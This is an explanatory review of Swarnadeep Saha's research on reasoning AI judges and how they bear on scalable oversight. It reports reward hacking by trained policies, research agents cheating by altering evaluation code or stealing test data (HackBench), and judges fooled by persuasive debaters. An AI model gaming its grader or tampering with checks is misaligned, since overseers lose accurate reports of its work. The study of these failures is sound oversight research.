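# Swarnadeep Saha's research on AI judges and its bearing on scalable oversight

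## What is an AI judge, and what does Saha claim for one that reasons?

Swarnadeep Saha is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Much of his work since 2023 concerns AI judges. A judge is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that evaluates answers written by itself or another model, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Saha and various co-authors have developed three methods for making a judge reason before it decides: Branch-Solve-Merge (2023), EvalPlanner (January 2025) and J1 (May 2025). RLLM, a 2026 follow-up, uses J1 judges to supply the reward for training other models. The work bears on AI safety because developers increasingly rely on AI models to check each other.

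### What a judge does

A judge takes an instruction and one or more answers to it, and returns an assessment. The EvalPlanner paper, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a small example. The instruction contains a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for only two facts, the name and the type of establishment. One answer adds the location and price range to these facts, while the other gives only the name and type. The judge writes a short plan (check that both facts are present, check that they are correct, look for extras), follows it, and picks the second answer because the first includes information the user didn't ask for.

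In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers and decides which is better. In pointwise judging, it scores one answer on its own. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 10. Training data is easier to get for pairs, since saying which of two answers is better takes less work than giving each a defensible score.

Developers use judges at several stages. On benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, a judge grades answers that no answer key covers. When a model is answering a user, a judge can choose among several candidate answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) calls this practice standard and asks whether more candidates always help if the judge is imperfect. They may not, because each extra candidate is another chance for the judge to overrate a bad answer. In training, the judge's scores can serve as the reward. *Pushing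 Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents the usual recipe as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or a judge scores them, and the developers update the model on the result.

An AI judge's errors make benchmark scores wrong, but when the judge is used to train another model, that model learns the errors.

Some of the errors are systematic. One is position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. Average accuracy can hide this bias. On one benchmark, a J1 judge was right on 74.6% of pairs in one order and 74.2% in the other, but on only 65.2% in both orders. Researchers therefore often report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders. A pointwise judge can't have this bias because it sees only one answer at a time, but it can produce ties by giving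 two answers the same score.

Length bias is the tendency to prefer a longer answer regardless of its quality. J1's prompt instructs the judge to disregard length, the order of the answers and the names of the assistants, but this doesn't guarantee that it will.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or, more loosely, the writing of language models in general. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a Meta experiment that tested for the looser kind. The researchers removed a section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from published computer-science papers and compared a model's replacement with the expert's original. Language-model judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers gave a judge a standard grading rubric, it scored the model's section higher every time. A preference for the model's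 section is not necessarily a mistake, since a model might sometimes write the better abstract, but that does not easily explain why the judge with the rubric scored it higher in every case.

### Scalar reward models, rule-based checkers and reasoning judges

An AI judge takes over the grader's role in reinforcement learning, where a model called the policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the policy learns therefore depends on the grader.

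The traditional grader is a scalar reward model, which outputs a number for the quality of an answer and no written reasoning. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. Write r(x, a) for its score on answer a to instruction x. If people chose a over b, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

averaged over all the pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of 2 in favour of a amounts to predicting that people prefer it about 88% of the time; a gap of zero amounts to a coin toss. Nothing in the formula asks why people preferred a. If the longer answer won in most of the training pairs, a model that simply scores length will do quite well.

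A rule-based checker does not depend on human taste. It compares the policy's answer with a known correct one and gives a fixed reward for a match and nothing otherwise, or, for code, it runs a set of tests. This works on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked against a known result, but not on tasks like writing a poem. It also fails on some tasks that have right answers, because a correct formula can take many forms and a simple rule will not match them all.

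A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict or a score. It can work with or without a reference answer, and developers can change what it looks for by changing its plain-English instructions. It takes more computation than a scalar model because it writes a page or so instead of outputting one number. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, describes training in which only the judge's score reaches the policy, so the reasoning can help the policy only by making the score better.

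All of these graders are open to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score well without getting better at what the grader was meant to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which Saha co-authored, shows how this can arise. The team asked an AI agent to build difficult benchmarks and measured difficulty by how badly other models scored. An agent that optimises only for low scores can make its tasks impossible. A broken task or a faulty grader produces the same low score as a hard problem, so the team added judges to review the benchmark and tested it on models whose results the agent never saw.

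A judge that reasons does not necessarily remove the problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a policy for Indian languages against a judge that reasons over two answers, scores them and ranks them. When the task called for English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often just copied the Indian-language source. The judge did not penalise the wrong language enough to prevent this. The paper also reports a trial that rewarded the shortest hidden reasoning. The judge never saw this reasoning, so it could not directly penalise its loss. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

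### Why scalable oversight needs something like a judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. AI judges are an obvious candidate for two different reasons.

One is volume. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports on HackBench, which Li and colleagues built to test whether models can find cheating in the logs of AI research agents, such as altering the evaluation code or stealing test data. The median log runs to more than a million characters. A log contains 264 commands on average, and typically one of them is the cheat. A person could find it in a few days, but nobody is going to do that for every run. Models can't yet do the job reliably either. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, got an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cheats and false alarms) of 64.88 out of 100.

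The other reason is that some work is too difficult for the available people to check. If a model writes a long argument in a specialist field, they may be unable to follow it however long they spend reading. A judge would then have to supply competence as well as labour, which raises the question of how anyone would know that the judge is right.

These two cases are easy to confuse, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. If people can check a sample of the judge's verdicts, they can measure how far to trust the rest. If they can't check any, they have to rely on something indirect, such as the judge's record on easier tasks or a procedure that makes errors easier to spot. Debate is one such procedure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a version in which one model proposes a solution, two models exchange short critiques and rebuttals, and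 a judge votes eight times on who won. A debater that gets six votes receives a reward of 0.75, and its opponent receives 0.25. So even this method, which is designed for the difficult case, depends on a judge and can reward debaters for whatever sways it.

### Saha's route to judges

Saha worked on explanation before he worked on AI judges. After a master's degree at IIT Delhi, he built tutoring systems at IBM Research in India. He then did his doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill under Mohit Bansal, who lists him as receiving a Google PhD Fellowship in 2022. His papers there dealt with models that explain their answers in a structured form. For example, PRover (2020) answers questions about a set of rules and produces a proof for each answer. He began Branch-Solve-Merge during an internship at FAIR in 2023, defended his thesis on multi-step reasoning in April 2024,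 and joined FAIR that August. He works on the alignment team with Jason Weston, a co-author on all the judge papers. Li and colleagues still listed him at FAIR on 30 October 2026.

The judge papers are joint work. Saha is first author of Branch-Solve-Merge and EvalPlanner, and last author of J1, whose first author is Chenxi Whitehouse. Saha and Whitehouse share first authorship of RLLM.

### What the authors claim

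The broadest claim comes from J1, whose authors hold that the quality of evaluation limits the progress of AI. Their argument is that judging enters at every stage of a model's development, so poor judgment anywhere holds back the rest. On their poster for the ICLR 2026 conference, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues add a remark from 2001 by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, to the effect that the key to successful AI is its ability to tell for itself whether it is working properly. (Sutton's remark is about a machine that can check itself. Whether people can rely on the check is a further question, and for oversight it's the main one.)

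J1 assumes this rather than showing it, since its experiments compare judges and don't measure what holds AI back. *Aligning Autoresearch* offers some support. Working alone, the benchmark-building agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which revealed almost nothing about the limits of a strong model. With a one-sentence instruction from a human researcher, the agent built a test of whether authors' replies resolve their peer reviewers' criticisms, and Opus 5 scored 83.1. When the agent was given a detailed specification and sources selected by a human, the score on that subject fell to 65.9. The comparison with the unaided agent is loose, because it rests on a single run of ten tasks on a subject the agent chose. But it suggests that AI research still needs people to decide what to measure and how.

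The main claim of EvalPlanner, by Saha and colleagues, is that evaluating a long answer to a complex instruction is chiefly a problem of planning and reasoning. Judging an essay requires several partly subjective criteria, such as relevance and clarity, while judging a mathematical solution requires checking each step. A fixed list of criteria will suit one of them badly, and nobody can write a new list by hand for every kind of question users ask. So the judge should plan its evaluation before carrying it out.

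The same authors, citing earlier research, say that written reasoning makes judging both more accurate and more transparent. The accuracy claim deserves more confidence, because benchmarks can test it and EvalPlanner's do. Transparency is harder to test, but the pub example shows why it is useful. The judge decided that the right answer was "French pub" and marked both answers down for saying only "pub". A reader may well think that pedantic, and can see exactly where it happened, which two scores alone would not have shown.

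Still, the reasoning a judge writes down may not be what produced its verdict. EvalPlanner's training counts reasoning as correct if it ends in the correct verdict, and J1's main reward also depends only on the verdict. A judge that reached the right verdict by a bad argument, or by a shortcut it never wrote down, would score as well as one that reasoned soundly. This is a problem for a supervisor who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the verdict.

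RLLM makes the claim closest to AI safety, that scalar reward models are prone to reward hacking because they do not reason. The reward hacking is well established, and earlier work that RLLM cites shows policies over-optimising scalar reward models. The cause is less certain. Another explanation is that training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any the reward model has seen, where its scores mean little. RLLM recognises this drift and says that it also makes untrained judges unreliable, including ones that reason. Testing the causal claim would require training policies against scalar and reasoning graders, then measuring separately whether their answers improved.

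The link between this work and scalable oversight is an inference rather than a stated aim. The main texts of the three judge papers don't use the term, and Saha describes his research as work on self-improving and "co-improving" models through robust reward models and scalable reinforcement learning. (Co-improvement means AI systems and human researchers making progress together, which Li and colleagues call a likely safer path.) 杨 does write that HackBench gives researchers a base for studying scalable oversight, though the phrase may be the reporter's own. The inference is still reasonable, because RLLM justifies training a policy without reference answers on the grounds that, as models grow more capable, more and more tasks will have no human-written answer.

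## How do Branch-Solve-Merge, EvalPlanner and J1 make a judge reason?

The three methods give the judge progressively more freedom in how it reasons. Branch-Solve-Merge prescribes the steps in prompts and involves no training. EvalPlanner keeps an outline (plan, execution, verdict) and trains the judge on its own good and bad attempts at filling it in. J1 uses reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and lets that training shape most of the reasoning.

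### Branch-Solve-Merge

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes three prompts for an ordinary language model and a short program that runs them in order. The branch prompt shows the model only the user's question and asks for a list of criteria. For a request to write about a trip to Hawaii, the list includes relevance and clarity; for a coding question, it might include correctness and readability. The solve prompt shows the model both answers and a single criterion, and asks it to score each answer (from 1 to 5, say) and explain the scores. The program repeats this for every criterion, then merges the scores by adding them up or asking the model to weigh them.

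To counter position bias, the program scores the answers twice, swapping their order the second time. It names a winner only if both runs agree, and otherwise records a tie.

Branch-Solve-Merge was tested on the writing questions of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations for which people have recorded which answer they prefer. With LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, it raised agreement with the human verdicts from 0.43 to 0.55. The share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers fell from 51.7% to 17.3%. LLaMA-2 is long obsolete, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with simpler methods is still informative. When the model wrote criteria and then judged on all of them at once, agreement stayed at 0.43, the same as when it gave a verdict without criteria. Asking for a verdict several times and taking the majority raised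 agreement to 0.52 with a similar amount of computation, so most of the gain was available without any criteria. Scoring each criterion separately did more for consistency, since with majority voting the verdict still changed with the order on 35.7% of pairs.

GPT-4 gained much less. Its agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and its position bias barely changed (17.3% to 17.0%). The smallest model tested, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, also gained little, with agreement rising from 0.39 to 0.41. On mathematics questions, LLaMA-2-70B with Branch-Solve-Merge reached an agreement of 0.64 and slightly beat GPT-4, but it had GPT-4's own solutions to compare the answers against.

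Unlike prompting, training can teach a model from its mistakes, but it needs examples of good judging. These are scarce because people have often recorded which answer they prefer, but rarely their reasons for preferring it.

### Training pairs without human labels

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) train a judge without human verdicts. They have a model answer a real user's instruction, then write a closely related instruction with a different meaning and a good answer to it. They treat this second answer as the worse response to the original instruction.

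One pair in J1's training data starts from a puzzle with contradictory clues about three objects in a line. Reversing two of the clues produces an altered puzzle in which the arrangement is possible. The answer to the altered puzzle is correctly reasoned, but its conclusion, "possible", is wrong for the original.

The worse answer is as fluent as the better one, so a judge can't pick it out by style. But the label saying which answer is better is only presumed correct, because nobody checks that the answer to the original instruction is good. The worse answer also nearly always fails in the same way, by answering a different question, so these pairs presumably give a judge little practice at spotting a subtle flaw in an answer that is on topic.

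For mathematics problems with known answers, EvalPlanner uses a simpler method. A model writes several solutions, and EvalPlanner labels those with the wrong final answer as worse. These labels are more reliable, though a solution can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

For each labelled pair of answers, Wang and colleagues had a judge write 15 judgments, kept one whose verdict matched the label, and trained the judge to imitate it. They then repeated this with the improved judge. Over five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The same model trained on human-labelled pairs reached only 85.6. This procedure discards the wrong judgments, whereas EvalPlanner also learns from them.

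### EvalPlanner

An EvalPlanner judge writes a plan z, an execution e that applies the plan to the two answers, and a verdict y. For an instruction x and answers a and b, Saha and colleagues write the probability of a verdict as

p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b)

The judge writes a plan from the instruction alone, applies it to the answers, and gives the resulting verdict. The sums cover every plan and execution it could have written. In practice, nobody computes these sums, and the judge writes one plan and one execution.

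The term p(z | x) contains neither a nor b, so a plan that follows the formula can't favour either answer. The researchers ensure this for the first plans they collect by showing the model only the instruction. The finished judge's prompt, however, includes both answers. Although the judge was trained on plans written without the answers, nothing prevents it from using them when it plans.

In the French pub example from the previous section, the plan contains three checks and a reference answer, which gives the type of establishment as "French pub". The execution follows this reference answer closely, so the judge pedantically faults both answers for leaving out "French". This does no harm here because both answers omit the word. If the answer with the extra facts had said "French pub", the judge would have had to weigh that dubious advantage against the extra facts.

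To make training data, the researchers sample 5 plans for each instruction and 8 executions of each plan, 4 for each order of the answers. This gives 40 traces, each made up of a plan, an execution and a verdict. A trace counts as correct if its verdict matches the label. The researchers then pair every correct trace with every incorrect one that has the same plan and the same order. For example, if three of four executions reach the right verdict, they form three pairs with the fourth. If all four are right or all four are wrong, they form no pairs, so training concentrates on cases the judge gets right only some of the time.

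The judge learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for training on preferences without a separate reward model. Write q for the judge's prompt, t⁺ for the correct trace and t⁻ for the incorrect one. DPO minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(t⁺|q) / π_ref(t⁺|q) ] − β log[ π(t⁻|q) / π_ref(t⁻|q) ] )

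Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a trace, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it, and β controls how close the model must stay to that copy. This is the loss for scalar reward models from the previous section, with the score r replaced by a log ratio.

The replacement comes from solving for the policy π that maximises a reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the frozen copy π_ref. That policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Rearranging for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt are subtracted. In effect, each training step makes the correct trace more likely and the incorrect one less likely, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

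This has an odd consequence for EvalPlanner. Saha and colleagues' formula pairs two traces that contain the same plan, so the plan's probability appears in both log ratios and cancels. The loss therefore directly trains the judge to execute plans well but not to choose better ones. However, Saha and colleagues say the training improves plans, and they once describe the traces as varying in plan as well as execution, so the formula may not capture everything they did. Plans could also change indirectly, since the same network writes both the plan and its execution.

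Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces, which teaches the judge the format. Two rounds of DPO follow, the first on 5,000 instructions and the second on about 17,000 new ones, with new traces from the improved judge. The final judge, built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 93.9 on RewardBench, compared with 84.0 for the untrained model. That was the best score for a judge that writes its reasoning, just ahead of the runner-up's 93.4, which took nearly four times as many training pairs. A single round of DPO gave 92.3 with 5,000 instructions and 92.5 with all 22,000, so the extra data helped mainly when the improved judge generated new traces for it.

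How much of the improvement is due to reasoning? The researchers trained simpler versions on 2,500 mathematics problems and tested them on RewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned on correct traces | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with DPO | 90.5 |

A judge trained to imitate good reasoning scored only 0.6 points higher than one trained on bare verdicts. DPO, which also taught the judge from its bad reasoning, added 3.7 points. Some of that gain may come from learning from pairs of good and bad examples rather than from the reasoning. The table doesn't include a judge trained to prefer right verdicts to wrong ones without reasoning, which would help separate the two effects.

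Another test compared three kinds of plan. Judges scored 83.9 when their plans had to be lists of criteria, much as in Branch-Solve-Merge, 84.8 when the plans had to be verification questions, and 86.8 when the plans could take any form. Prescribing a structure therefore seems to have lowered the judges' scores, at least at this stage of training.

### J1

J1 uses the same kind of synthetic pairs, about 17,000 from real chatbot conversations and 5,000 from mathematics problems. Whitehouse and colleagues know which answer in each pair is supposed to be worse, so a simple rule can check the judge's verdict, even when the task was to write a poem. This makes judging a verifiable task, and they can train the judge on it directly with reinforcement learning.

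The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The current model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, five in J1's case. Each output i gets a reward r_i, which the algorithm turns into an advantage:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Suppose two of five verdicts are right and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.4, so each correct trace has an advantage of about 1.2 and each incorrect one about −0.8. Training then makes every word of the correct traces more likely and every word of the incorrect ones less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by changing the model, and a penalty may discourage drift from a reference copy. If all five verdicts are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

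The main difference from EvalPlanner is that the judge always learns from traces it has just written, whereas EvalPlanner refreshes its traces once, between the two rounds of DPO. *DeepSeekMath* had already given some reason to expect constant refreshing to help. In that paper, a mathematics model trained on its own current outputs did about as well early on as one trained on outputs from the starting model, and later did clearly better.

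J1's basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The researchers also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders of the two answers. When the training data includes both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so it earns the same average basic reward as a judge that flips a coin. Under the consistency reward it earns nothing, while the coin-flipper is still rewarded a quarter of the time. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter judge, the consistency reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, though many verdicts still changed with the order.

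J1 trains a pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time, using pairs of answers to the same instruction. The pairs show which answer is better but don't include correct scores. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair and have the judge score the two answers separately, from 0 to 10. Both scoring traces get a reward of 1 if the better answer received the higher score. The reward therefore depends only on which answer scored higher, not on whether either score was right. Scores of 9.1 and 9.0 would get the same reward as 9 and 2, and in practice J1's scores bunch between 8 and 10. The paper's best judge, J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, trains on both pairwise and pointwise judging.

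In one of its published traces, the judge compares two answers to a problem that asks for the total of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The judge first solves the problem itself. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so the answer is 5 × 21 = 105. The judge then confirms that answer A reaches 105 by sound steps and finds the addition error that makes answer B wrong.

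### What the training added

Whitehouse and colleagues compared this judge with Qwen3-32B, the model it started from, and with OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two strong reasoning models from the first half of 2025. They used RewardBench, described above, and four other benchmarks. PPE combines human preferences with answers of known correctness, and RM-Bench tests whether style distracts the judge from small errors. JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, while FollowBenchEval tests whether the judge can pick the answer that meets a list of constraints. On these last two, the judge must be right with the answers in both orders.

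| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 66.5 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 93.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 88.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 70.8 | 71.4 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 70.0 | 77.1 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

J1 has the best average and beats both o3 and R1 on three benchmarks, despite having only 32 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. It loses narrowly to both on PPE and clearly to o3 on JudgeBench. Training added only 0.6 points on JudgeBench, or about two of its 350 pairs. Hard subject matter can't fully explain that small gain, because the same training added 15 points on PPE's graduate-level science questions.

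The average gain of 3.5 points is modest partly because Qwen3-32B already reasons before it answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was not trained to do this, gained 10.7 points from the J1 recipe. J1 helped less when the model was already a good judge, as was the case for Branch-Solve-Merge with GPT-4.

Two other comparisons help separate the effect of the training method from that of written reasoning. On the same Llama model and the same kind of pairs, J1 averaged 75.0 and EvalPlanner 73.2, so moving from two rounds of DPO to continuous reinforcement learning added about two points, although EvalPlanner scored half a point higher on RewardBench alone. The researchers also trained a scalar reward model on J1's data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model as their smallest judge. The reasoning judge beat it on four of the five benchmarks and scored 2.6 points higher on average.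 This is fairly direct evidence that writing out reasoning makes a judge more accurate, although the two also learned by different methods.

The evidence for planning is weaker. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the small judge with two prompts. It averaged 62.1 when asked to write a plan and then execute it, as in EvalPlanner, and 61.8 when asked to think before answering. Another of their experiments suggests that a gap this small means little. Giving wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of zero lowered the average from 61.8 to 60.4. By the GRPO formula this change should have no effect, because when there are only two possible rewards, the advantages are the same whatever the rewards' values. The 1.4-point drop is therefore probably due to chance or to some detail of the set-up that the formula leaves out.

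So planning as a separate stage gave no measurable benefit when the judge's reasoning was trained with reinforcement learning. This weakens the case for EvalPlanner's emphasis on planning, but only partly, because the "think first" prompt asks the judge for its evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, which is much of what an EvalPlanner plan contains. The judge may well need these things without needing to write them in a separate plan first. The J1 paper also reports that the judge learned to set out criteria and write reference answers, but the prompt had asked for both, so it is unclear how much of this came from training.

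## Does a reasoning judge prevent reward hacking when it supplies the reward?

On the evidence so far, a reasoning judge alone does not prevent reward hacking. Small models trained against judges from Saha's group got better at mathematics, so they did not learn only to fool the judge. But those experiments did not measure reward hacking, and a controlled study by other researchers found that it occurred with reasoning judges too.

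The EvalPlanner and J1 papers tested judges on benchmarks, where the answers being judged are fixed. A policy in training is harder to judge because it keeps changing its answers toward whatever the judge rewards. Saha and colleagues left using EvalPlanner judges as reward models to future work. RLLM studied this in 2026, using judges trained with the J1 recipe.

### Training the judge, then the policy

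In the first of RLLM's two stages, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge on the policy's own answers. The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each problem in a set drawn mainly from mathematics and physics. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. Balancing the two labels left 18,774 examples. The judge, built on Qwen3-32B, read a problem and one answer, reasoned about them, and gave a score of 1 or 0. As in J1, reinforcement learning rewarded the judge when its score matched the label.

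The trained judge then supplies the reward for the policy, which writes eight answers to each problem and learns from their scores by GRPO. The objective is to maximise

E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here D is the set of problems, π is the policy, and r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to problem x. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second term, which also appears in the derivation of DPO, penalises the policy for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy of the initial policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's current answers. It starts at zero and grows as the policy favours answers that π_ref would rarely write, which are also the answers the judge is least prepared to score.

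RLLM sets the penalty's weight, β, to only 0.001. If training makes the policy 22,000 times as likely to write a certain answer, the log ratio for that answer is about 10 and the penalty is 0.01, while a favourable score from the judge gives a reward of 1. Any protection against reward hacking therefore has to come almost entirely from the judge.

In the main experiment, the policy trains on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't reliably verify. One problem is to find all real polynomials p such that p(x² + 1) = p(x)² + 1, and its reference answer is a nested expression with a variable number of layers. Neither the policy nor the judge has access to the reference answers at this stage. The method still depends on reference answers because GPT-OSS-120B used them to label the judge's training data.

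### What the policies learned

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the policies on five mathematics contests with numerical answers and on a set of physics problems. This table gives the percentage of correct answers after training with different graders:

| Grader | Written reasoning? | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | No | 29.8 | 13.2 |
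| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | No | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| J1-Qwen3-32B | Yes | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The J1 judge gave the best results on both subjects. Skywork, the top public reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, raised the policy's mathematics score by less than a point. The gap between J1 and Skywork was larger when the researchers tested the policy without its long hidden reasoning, which is also how they had trained it. In that mode, J1 raised accuracy from 10.3 to 31.3, and Skywork raised it to 17.4.

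It is less clear how much of this is due to the judge's reasoning. The J1 judge has about four times as many parameters as the scalar models and starts from a different base model. The closest match in the table is between Skywork and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are the same size and from the same model family. Llama, the reasoning judge, did no better than Skywork, but it had no special training as a judge, so this isn't a clean comparison either. But Qwen3-1.7B did better than all three scalar models despite being much smaller, which suggests that reasoning helps if the model is good at it.

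Even that 3.6-point gain is puzzling, because when Whitehouse and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B as a judge on held-out answers, it was right only 56.6% of the time, not far above chance. The policy may have benefited partly from the training process itself, regardless of how accurate the reward was.

The reference answers also let the researchers compare the judge with a rule-based checker. On the same hard-to-verify problems, the policy reached 35.7 with the checker and 43.2 with a J1 judge that saw the reference answers. But these problems were chosen because the checker handles them badly. On problems it handles well, the policy scored 39.6 with the checker and 40.9 with the judge. The judge's main advantage over a checker is that it makes more problems usable for training.

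RLLM also covers open-ended requests, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Here the judge was an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy. It compared every pair of the eight answers to each prompt in both orders, and each answer's reward was its average score over its 14 comparisons. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival, this training raised the policy's win rate from 6.4% to 8.5%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 6.0%. On creative writing, the win rate rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, slightly below the 15.8% reached with Athene.

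Comparing answers was important. The win rate on hard prompts fell to 5.3% when the same judge scored answers one at a time, and rose to 10.1% when it compared them in threes. But GPT-4.1 decided which answers won on Arena-Hard, so these figures show that one AI judge favored the kind of answers another had rewarded. They don't directly measure what people would prefer.

### When training the judge helps

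Whitehouse and colleagues give two conditions for success. One is a large enough generator–verifier gap, meaning the judge must be more capable than the policy. When they trained a 1.7B judge on its own answers, its accuracy hardly moved, from 56.6% to 56.9%. The policy trained with it scored 37.8, a point below the policy trained with the untrained judge. The same training raised the 32B judge's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1% and its policy's score from 41.9 to 43.4.

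One of their examples shows how a weak judge can miss the same things as the policy. The problem asks for a range that must contain the lowest energy of a physical system. The policy gave too wide a range because it overlooked that one of the computed values was an upper limit. The 1.7B judge retraced the policy's argument and accepted it, while the 32B judge identified the limit and rejected the answer.

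Still, the paper's claim that the gap is "essential" is too strong. A policy can improve without any gap, as happened with the untrained 1.7B judge. Qwen3-8B also improved when it judged itself, from 57.7 to 61.8, and replacing that judge with the J1 32B judge raised the result only to 62.3. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a small judge gained nothing from being trained on its own answers.

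The other condition is on-policy judge training, where the judge trains on answers from the policy it will later reward. The researchers used the same recipe to train two more 32B judges, one on answers from a Llama model and one on answers from Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on new answers from the model they had trained on. But when they supplied the reward for the Qwen3-1.7B policy, it scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly worse than the 41.9 it scored with an untrained judge. A judge that is more accurate on a benchmark is therefore not necessarily a better source of reward.

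These differences are small. Most of the J1 judge's 1.5-point advantage over its untrained version comes from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the score rose from 26.7 to 33.3. On HMMT 2025, the score fell by 3.5 points. The judge's training data is also "on-policy" only at the start of the policy's training, because the judge learns from answers the policy generated before that training and isn't retrained as the policy changes. Reward hacking is most likely late in training, when the judge's examples are most out of date.

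### Did any of these policies hack their reward?

RLLM doesn't measure reward hacking directly. It comes closest with curves for one policy that show the judge's reward alongside accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest during training. It doesn't include matching curves for the scalar models.

The contest results are nevertheless good indirect evidence. Persuasive writing can't make a wrong number right, so the J1-trained policy must have learned some mathematics. It may also have learned some tricks that fool the judge, but they didn't outweigh the gain.

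The scalar models did worse. Training with Athene lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by more than five points from where it started, and both scalar models tested on Qwen3-8B lowered its score too. Reward hacking could explain these drops, but so could a reward that was merely inaccurate. To tell which, we would need to know whether Athene's own scores rose as accuracy fell.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a longer paper that Saha co-authored and that includes RLLM, shows how much damage an imperfect grader can do. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complex answers, using different models to check each answer against a reference. A 1.5B checker agreed with human labels on 82.7% of a set of difficult cases, but the policy trained with it fell from 12.5% to 0.4% on AIME 2024. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the labels on 95.2% of cases,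 the policy rose to 22.7%. The two checkers differ in size as well as reasoning ability, so this is evidence for using accurate graders, not specifically reasoning graders.

### A direct test

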